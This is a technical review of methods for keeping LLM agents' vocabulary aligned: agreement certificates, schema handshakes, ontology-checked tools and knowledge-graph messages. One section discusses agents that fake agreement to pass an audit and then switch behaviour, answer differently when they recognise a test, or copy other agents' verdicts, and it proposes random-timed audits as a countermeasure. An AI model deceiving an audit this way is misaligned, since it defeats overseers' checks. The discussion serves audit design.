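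The reference answers came from fixed rules applied to GPT-4.1's ratings, so they contain some errors. On a smaller sample, the majority of five human annotators agreed with them 84% of the time about intention and 98% about instructions. Even so, two agents given different definitions of "harmful" might both ignore those definitions and pass an audit. If an update later made one agent follow its definition, the two would start to disagree.

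An audit could ask for reasons as well as verdicts, but reasons are hard to compare. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, examined a related problem, in which a committee of agents, some possibly hostile, judges a claim. They compared a certificate for the verdict alone with one that also covers the reasoning. At the same level of guarantee, the second was no safer and approved no more decisions. Honest agents explained the same verdict in such varied ways that the text comparison often couldn't separate them from hostile agents who had changed only the reasoning. A stricter output format reduced the variation among honest agents about twentyfold.

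The record of the reasoning had one modest use: it could help an auditor without the agents' original texts distinguish a faithful statement from an altered one. Checking statements against the record ranked the faithful one higher about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for a record of the verdict alone. It worked best when the alteration replaced the reasoning, but Xu and colleagues found no useful ability to detect a change of scope, such as 12 months becoming 30 days.

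### Agents that answer strategically

The protocol assumes that agents answer honestly. A hostile agent could fake agreement to get a term certified, then use it differently. Schoenegger and colleagues argue that the agent would have to recognise the audit, foresee the effect of its answers, keep up the deception and switch back later. They considered this "likely beyond current architectures". That was optimistic for a security procedure even in February 2026, and models have become much more capable since.

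An agent might also pass without intending to deceive. A list of isolated events, each with a question about one term, doesn't look like ordinary work, so a model may answer more carefully than it would in the middle of a task. If agents can read the public ledger before they answer, one could copy the other's verdicts. Hiding both sets of answers until the audit ends would prevent this. For more capable agents, Schoenegger and colleagues suggest audits at random times and events held back for a later test.

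Researchers can also study words in ordinary messages, without asking the agents anything. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compared posts by AI agents on the social network Moltbook with posts by people on Reddit. It represented each use of a word as a point in a numerical space, where uses in similar contexts lie close together, and measured the distance between the two groups' uses. An agent would find this harder to prepare for than direct questions. But "active customers" probably appears in much the same sentences whether the period is 12 months or 30 days, so the method could easily miss that difference.

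### Certificates and definitions

Certification tests whether agents use a term alike, which KQML and FIPA-ACL did not do. It gives developers a practical check related to Gruber's idea of ontological commitment, and its public record of verdicts fits Singh's demand that meaning be open to outsiders. Counting contradictions is also far easier than verifying the older languages' belief-based definitions. The computation needed to verify them was a major obstacle, according to a critic cited in *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017), and some agent programming languages ignored the definitions.

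But a certificate contains no definition, so a new reporting agent couldn't learn from it that "active" means 12 months, or how to classify a customer whose only purchase was refunded. Yuan and colleagues argue that agents need stable identifiers for concepts, along with units, time zones and rules that a program can check, but the certification protocol has stable identifiers only for events.

Adding agents is also simpler with a definition, because each agent needs to be checked only against the definition. With certificates, agents are checked in pairs, and ten agents form 45 pairs. The number of questions need not grow as quickly as the number of pairs, because all the agents could judge the same events once and a program could then compare every pair. If only some pairs have certificates, disagreements can add up. When agents A and B differ on 5% of events, and so do B and C, A and C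 may differ on as many as 10%, even if no agent ever answers "neutral".

Two agents can also agree and both be wrong. If the sales and billing agents both used 30 days, the test would find no contradictions. To detect the error, the company would need to write down the 12-month rule, apply it to the audit events and compare each agent's answers with the results. In the original case, this comparison would also show that the billing agent needs correcting, because it would contradict the definition for 31% of customers while the sales agent would match it.

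## Restoring a common vocabulary by schema, graph or tool design

Certification can reveal that the sales and billing agents disagree about "active", but it gives neither a definition to adopt. Some designers have therefore gone back to written definitions, though usually for only a small part of what their agents discuss. They have tried schemas that list what a booking must contain, tools that accept only the names of real machines, and messages that point to entries in a common database.

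### A schema that agents lock before they start

*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025, revised 2026), by Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues at Cisco, proposes two new layers on top of existing network protocols. The lower layer handles addressing, performatives and message order. The upper layer, called the semantic layer, handles content and relies on a *shared context*, a machine-readable definition of the concepts, tasks and parameters in one domain. Each context's name includes a version number, as in `urn:contexts:travel:v2.1`.

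Two agents begin with a handshake:

1. Agent A lists the contexts it supports, for example travel 2.1 and supply chain 1.0.
2. Agent B chooses one that it also supports.
3. Agent A confirms the choice. From then on, the content of every message must fit that context.

The handshake is simpler than FIPA's search for a shared ontology, and it always fixes the version.

In their example, agent A needs a flight from LAX (Los Angeles) to New York "for next Tuesday". The travel context requires an origin code, a destination code and a date, so the semantic layer tries to fill these in, a step the researchers call *grounding*:

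| Parameter | Words in the request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `origin_code` | LAX | LAX |
| `date` | next Tuesday | 2025-11-04 |
| `dest_code` | New York | Ambiguous |

New York has several airports, so the layer sends a query that names the parameter and the ambiguous value. The receiver's semantic layer also validates incoming messages and starts a similar exchange if a concept is undefined or has more than one meaning.

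"Next Tuesday" is ambiguous too, since some people mean the coming Tuesday and others the one after. Fleming and colleagues mention this risk earlier in their paper, but in the example the layer resolves the phrase to 4 November without requesting clarification. Either date would pass validation. A language model still has to interpret the sentence before the schema can check the result, and it may miss an ambiguity when the value it produces is valid.

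The renewal order would likewise be safe only if the company's schema required the time window. If the schema had only a customer status field, the sales agent could enter "active" and the order would pass.

### Guessing, asking and asking with a schema

Fleming and colleagues tested the grounding and the queries, but not the handshake. They compared three ways of handling a request. In the first, the agent guessed, making one call to its model with no chance to ask questions. In the second, free clarification, the agent could first ask a question in its own words. In the third, the agent used the schema to mark each field as grounded, ambiguous or missing, and the protocol sent a query about every ambiguous or missing field.

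They used two datasets. AmbigNQ has general-knowledge questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous and 830 clear. They also took 330 flight requests from SGD, a collection of dialogues in which people arrange things such as travel. Each request had three free-text fields and a choice of eight airlines. The researchers labelled the 57 requests that left the airline open as ambiguous. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of model calls in brackets.

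| Requests | Model | Guessing | Free clarification | With the schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ, ambiguous | Claude Sonnet | 35% (1.00) | 44% (1.10) | 52% (2.00) |
| AmbigNQ, ambiguous | Gemma | 25% (1.00) | 28% (1.31) | 38% (2.00) |
| AmbigNQ, clear | Claude Sonnet | 69% (1.00) | 73% (1.01) | 69% (1.00) |
| AmbigNQ, clear | Gemma | 50% (1.00) | 50% (1.24) | 50% (1.00) |
| SGD, ambiguous | Claude Sonnet | 0% (1.00) | 67% (2.93) | 72% (1.00) |
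| SGD, ambiguous | Gemma | 16% (1.00) | 75% (3.00) | 88% (1.00) |
| SGD, clear | Claude Sonnet | 23% (1.00) | 33% (1.96) | 66% (1.00) |
| SGD, clear | Gemma | 29% (1.00) | 52% (2.07) | 86% (1.00) |

On ambiguous requests, the schema beat guessing by 13 to 72 percentage points. It beat free clarification by only 5 to 13 points, and the 5-point gain for Sonnet on SGD is about three bookings out of 57. The researchers ran each test once and did not check for statistical significance. They also counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected text or was contained in it, so "York" would pass for "New York".

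Free clarification seems to have done badly on AmbigNQ mainly because the agents rarely asked. Sonnet averaged 1.10 calls, which suggests it asked for clarification on roughly one ambiguous question in ten.

Resolving ambiguity can't explain all of the gain on SGD, because accuracy on the clear requests also rose, from 23% to 66% with Sonnet. One explanation is that "clear" refers only to the airline, so a clear request could still lack another field. An agent with the schema could ask about that field, but a guessing agent could not. The list of fields may also have helped the models put their answers in the expected form.

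The call counts understate how many calls the schema would need in practice. An ambiguous flight request took a single call because a program supplied the missing answers from the dataset without calling a model. If another language-model agent had to answer, each reply would take another call.

That program, which the researchers call an oracle, was also always right. Assuming correct answers is reasonable for some questions, since the sales agent can correctly report that it meant 12 months. But the agent also has to understand the question, and agent A in NLIP's read-back example apparently did not.

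### What the list of candidates contributed

The schema gave the agent a list of possible values, which were the eight airlines for SGD and the different readings of a question for AmbigNQ. Fleming and colleagues removed these lists to measure their effect and kept the rest of the protocol. They ran this test only with Sonnet and used 300 of the AmbigNQ questions.

| Ambiguous requests | Guessing | Free clarification | Schema with list | Schema without list |
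|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 33% | 41% | 51% | 35% |
| SGD | 0% | 68% | 72% | 72% |

On AmbigNQ, removing the list eliminated almost all of the protocol's advantage over guessing, and the protocol then performed worse than free clarification. On SGD, removing the list made no difference. The researchers explain that an agent can notice that a traveller hasn't named an airline without knowing which airlines exist, but it needs specific knowledge to notice that a question has several readings.

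This is convincing for SGD, but the AmbigNQ call counts suggest another problem. Without the list, the system made two calls for every question, clear or ambiguous, so it apparently always asked for clarification. The oracle always replied, yet accuracy was only two points above guessing. Perhaps the clarifying questions were too vague for the replies to resolve the ambiguity. If so, an agent may gain little from asking "What do you mean?" and needs to ask about the right distinction.

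The list may also have made the test too easy. With it, both models sorted the questions almost perfectly despite their very different abilities, averaging 1.00 calls on clear questions and 2.00 on ambiguous ones. A question listed with several readings is obviously ambiguous, and the readings presumably came from the dataset's annotators. In the renewal case, the equivalent would be a schema entry that gives 30 days and 12 months as possible meanings of "active", and whoever wrote that entry would already have discovered the mismatch.

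### Tools that accept only known identifiers

A single piece of factory equipment often has several names. *The Semantic Training Gap*, the Siemens study that found agents could use different versions of a station hierarchy, gives the example of a temperature sensor that is TT-4201 to engineers, %IW64 in the machine's control program and ReflowZone4 in the production software. An agent that sees all three names may treat them as three sensors.

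The study identifies two sources of drift on the same analytics platform besides the versions. Agents could refer to one machining station as "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area", because the tools accepted any text. The platform also failed to share tools between agents: one access point offered four, while the gateway meant to combine them offered none. This second problem is of a different kind, because two agents with different tools can agree on every term and still give different answers. The study doesn't report how often any of this caused an error.

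Its remedy is to build the ontology into the tools. A file for each industry defines the stations, products, failure codes, operator certificates and other facts in 45 named lists and tables. Three operations use it whenever an agent calls a tool:

- *Resolve* looks up the identifier. If it does not exist, the software blocks the call and returns the valid ones.
- *Contextualize* adds what the ontology contains about the item, such as its possible faults and the regulations that apply to it.
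- *Annotate* attaches this context and the ontology's version to the result.

All agents in a session must use the same version.

The study describes an error that *resolve* would have prevented. Someone asked an agent about defects at the bonding station on an aerospace production line, and the agent searched for "BOND-1". The station's identifier was S4, so the database returned nothing. The agent concluded that the station's quality was excellent, although the station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week. With the check in place, the agent receives an error and a list of the station identifiers, S1 to S6, and tries again with S4.

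A separate experiment tested this on simulated data for five kinds of factory and a warehouse. The model Qwen3-32B answered 72 routine questions twice, first with tools that accepted any text and then with tools that accepted only identifiers from the ontology. It invented 31 identifiers (43%) with the free-text tools and none with the restricted tools, where all 72 results were correct.

The zero follows from the design, because the software rejects invented identifiers. The model also chose the right identifier every time, which is more informative, but most simulated sites had only six stations and no question was deliberately ambiguous. The study acknowledges that an ordinary list of permitted values would probably have prevented most of the inventions, so the experiment doesn't show what the rest of the ontology added. It also tested one agent with a database, so it didn't measure drift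 between agents.

Details of the free-text results are also inconsistent. The results table has 27 empty results from valid queries in addition to the 31 invented identifiers, but according to the text, 27 of those 31 identifiers produced the empty results.

### Messages that point into a common graph

Ben Khaled and Monticolo (2026), in *G2CP*, remove natural language from the messages between agents altogether. Their agents share a knowledge graph, a database in which nodes represent things such as parts, faults and repair procedures, and edges of different types connect them. A message has a performative, as in FIPA-ACL, but its content is an operation on the graph. An agent that wants the repair procedure for a bearing sends:

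```
REQUEST
TRAVERSE FROM {Part:B-4521} VIA {addressed_by}
DEPTH 1 RETURN SUBGRAPH
```

The receiver starts at the node for bearing B-4521, follows all edges of the type `addressed_by` for one step and returns what it finds. In general, let $S_0$ be the starting nodes and $N(S)$ the nodes that one permitted edge connects to from $S$. Each step adds the new neighbours:

$$S_{i+1} = S_i \cup N(S_i).$$

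After $h$ steps, the receiver has the set $S_h$. The result depends only on the operation and the graph, so the sender can check a reply by running the same operation on the graph. Munindar Singh had found that FIPA-ACL lacked this kind of public test.

In one test case, a user reports that a hydraulic press has a grinding noise at 1200 rpm, fluctuating pressure and an oil temperature of 85°C. The system proceeds as follows:

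1. A language model picks out the three symptoms.
2. A program matches each symptom to the most similar node in the graph.
3. The model classifies the request as a diagnosis, so the diagnostic agent has to follow the edge types `causes` and `indicates`, for two steps.
4. All the paths meet at one fault, wear in bearing B-4521.
5. The agent responsible for repairs receives that node and finds the matching procedure.

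Agents that wrote to each other in English failed on the same case. The diagnostic agent suggested bearing wear or cavitation in the pump, the repair agent found two procedures and couldn't tell which applied, and the user received generic advice.

Ben Khaled and Monticolo compared four systems on 500 synthetic questions about the press. All four used the same graph and the same language models.

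| | Free text | JSON messages | Single agent | Graph operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 67% | 74% | 71% | 90% |
| Claims without support in the graph | 23% | 18% | 14% | 2% |
| Failures caused by miscommunication | 31% | 19% | 0% | 0% |

The graph operations also used 73% fewer tokens than free text. A single agent, which has no teammates to misunderstand, did slightly better than the team using free text. Part of the protocol's benefit therefore comes from recovering performance lost by dividing up the work, but the team using it still beat the single agent by 19 points.

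Exact references were only part of the benefit. Removing one feature at a time lowered accuracy from 90% to 82% for explicit node identifiers, 78% for restrictions on edge types, and 74% for restrictions on the number of steps. The two restrictions guide the receiver's search rather than specify what the sender means.

The researchers also tried 21 real maintenance cases from two companies. The graph system diagnosed 18 correctly and the free-text system 11. The researchers did not test JSON messages or a single agent on these cases.

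A graph could solve the renewal problem by connecting a node for the renewal campaign to each of the 4,000 customers. The sales agent could refer to that node, and the billing agent would reach the same people. Neither would have to interpret "active", because the graph would list the customers the term covers. But somebody would have to update the connections as customers passed the 12-month limit.

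### Who writes the vocabulary

In each of these systems, people settle the meanings in advance, as the PACT developers did in the 1990s. *The Semantic Training Gap* estimates that writing the file for one industry takes four to eight hours, plus one to three days if the author has to research the industry first. That estimate was for simulated sites where the author had defined every machine. In an old factory, somebody would first have to work out which machine each inherited name refers to.

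Ben Khaled and Monticolo estimate that building a new graph takes 200 to 500 hours. For the hydraulic press, two engineers extracted 89 components and 45 types of fault from a 312-page manual. An analysis of 200 synthetic repair records suggested more than 1,200 further connections. Three technicians then reviewed everything, corrected 127 errors and added 89 missing connections.

People may also disagree about what the vocabulary should say. *The Semantic Training Gap* notes that two business units may define "cycle time" differently, but it deals only with "what happens after the humans agree and the AI still does not know". The sales and billing departments had not yet agreed on what "active customer" meant. Writing a vocabulary might still have helped them, because an engineer who had to fill in a single entry for the term would probably have asked which period to use.

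G2CP's agents can also extend the graph. For example, if a certain sensor reading accompanies a fault in 15 of 20 past cases, an agent may propose a new edge between the two. This keeps the graph current, but each agent holds a local copy of the part it needs and the message format has no field for the graph's version, so two agents could run the same operation on different graphs. Ben Khaled and Monticolo's proof that all agents get the same result assumes a fixed graph.

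### Terms that the vocabulary lacks

The Siemens design handles unknown identifiers well because the agent gets an error it can act on. It gives less protection when a tool has no parameter for something the user wants. For example, if a manager asks for defects since a new adhesive arrived, but the tool accepts only a station, the agent may report all the defects at that station.

Fleming and colleagues let agents negotiate the meaning of an undefined concept and then add it to the shared context, but they don't explain how. Unless the agents also change the version number, a third agent could lock travel 2.1 and get a context without the new concept. Agents also ask only about missing details that the schema requires. The paper lists service class among the details missing from a request for a ticket to New York, but its booking schema doesn't require service class, so an agent wouldn't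 ask for it.

G2CP can lose a term during matching. Its matching program links a word to the most similar node only if the similarity exceeds 0.85. Otherwise, the published procedure leaves the word out and continues with the rest, with no step for reporting the omission. If one of the three symptoms of the hydraulic press had no match, the agents would exchange precise messages about only the other two.

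The system's three wrong diagnoses on real cases all involved such gaps: a custom-built part missing from the graph, a kind of failure nobody had recorded, and an "intermittent noise" too vague to match reliably. Ben Khaled and Monticolo concede that agents using free text can sometimes fill a gap from general knowledge, at the risk of making something up.

### Valid identifiers that are wrong

Checking an identifier against a vocabulary can show that it exists, but not that it is the one the sender needs. In the Siemens experiment with free text, the model produced 14 identifiers that existed in the database, but three belonged to the wrong industry. The identifier S4 means the bonding station in the aerospace file and tablet compression in the pharmaceutical one. If two agents had loaded different files, both would accept S4. The rule that all agents in a session use the same ontology should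 prevent this, as long as the software enforces it for every agent.

Even in G2CP, an agent can send a valid operation that requests the wrong thing. Under the formal definition, a search follows edges only in the direction they point. In one of the paper's examples, a `causes` edge runs from a fault, a degraded seal, to its symptom, a drop in pressure. An agent that followed `causes` from the symptom would not reach the fault and would get no error. The working system presumably handles this, given its accuracy. But an agent can't tell from the name alone which way `causes` points, and it has to know.

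Matching can also go wrong before the first message. If a technician's "main bearing" is matched to the node for a different bearing, every later agent will consistently refer to the wrong part. An audit that repeats the operations would confirm each step and miss the error, because it starts from the node rather than from what the technician meant.

Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, measured how often valid output is wrong on a simple task. Four open models turned 300 restaurant orders into structured objects, and a program compared every field with the correct answer. The best model, GPT-OSS 120B, always followed the schema, but only 81% of its objects were completely right, no better than the 83% when the prompt merely described the schema. The scoring was strict, and some errors would have been harmless.

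When a customer asked for "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado", Qwen3-30B ordered two with avocado. It also accepted a request for pineapple on a burger, although the menu did not offer it. Checking orders against a list of permitted additions would have caught the pineapple but not the extra avocado, because avocado was a valid choice. Li recommends checking each object against the menu and the safety rules, and asking the customer when a check fails.

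Filling in a schema from a long conversation is probably harder still. Singh and colleagues report that the best model's values matched the answer key 83.0% of the time for short texts, but only 23.7% for meeting transcripts.

A fixed structure helps preserve a value once it is in a message, as JSON did in Zeng's relay with a weak model, but it preserves a wrong value just as well.

### A proposed rule against guessing

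*Ontology-based Semantic Interaction for Internet of Agents* (2026), by Zhang, Li and colleagues at the software company AsiaInfo, proposes rules for agents that use different vocabularies. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, and was last updated in October. It is an individual proposal with no formal standing as a standard.

Under the draft, a message may contain ordinary language, but anything that affects a decision needs an identifier from a named version of an ontology. The receiver must not guess an identifier from a label or repair an ambiguous one. It checks whether the two sides' terms are compatible and reaches one of three results:

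| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Compatible | The receiver has validated every required term and condition |
| Incompatible | The check found a conflict, such as a different unit |
| Indeterminate | The receiver could not complete the check, for example because a mapping is missing |

It may treat the terms as compatible only in the first case. The third result is useful because it separates "we disagree" from "we don't know whether we agree". NLIP's registrar lost this distinction when it replaced an X with False.

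Agents that use different ontologies need a mapping that the receiver accepts. The mapping must specify the versions, the direction and the conditions under which it holds. The receiver must not assume that it also works in reverse, because a term like "active customer" may be safe to translate in only one direction.

The draft has become much stricter within a few months. In an example from the February version (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a mapping between two medical services with a confidence score of 0.91 was enough for one agent to find the other. In the October version, even a similarity of 0.99 leaves the result indeterminate until the receiver has accepted a mapping. A matching program or a language model may suggest a mapping, but its score does not count as acceptance.

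Both versions also let a sender attach a meaning to an abbreviation. "LLM" can stand for a large language model or a Master of Laws, and a request to translate a computing document can specify the language model. A receiver whose rules allow only computing terms in such a request would reject the law degree, but it would not detect a wrong choice between two computing terms.

Zhang and colleagues leave industry-specific ontologies to others, so the draft doesn't define "customer" or "active customer". A billing agent that followed the draft would have to treat the sales agent's term as indeterminate until someone supplied a mapping. This would prevent it from sending the offer to the wrong group, but it might not send the offer at all until it had the mapping.
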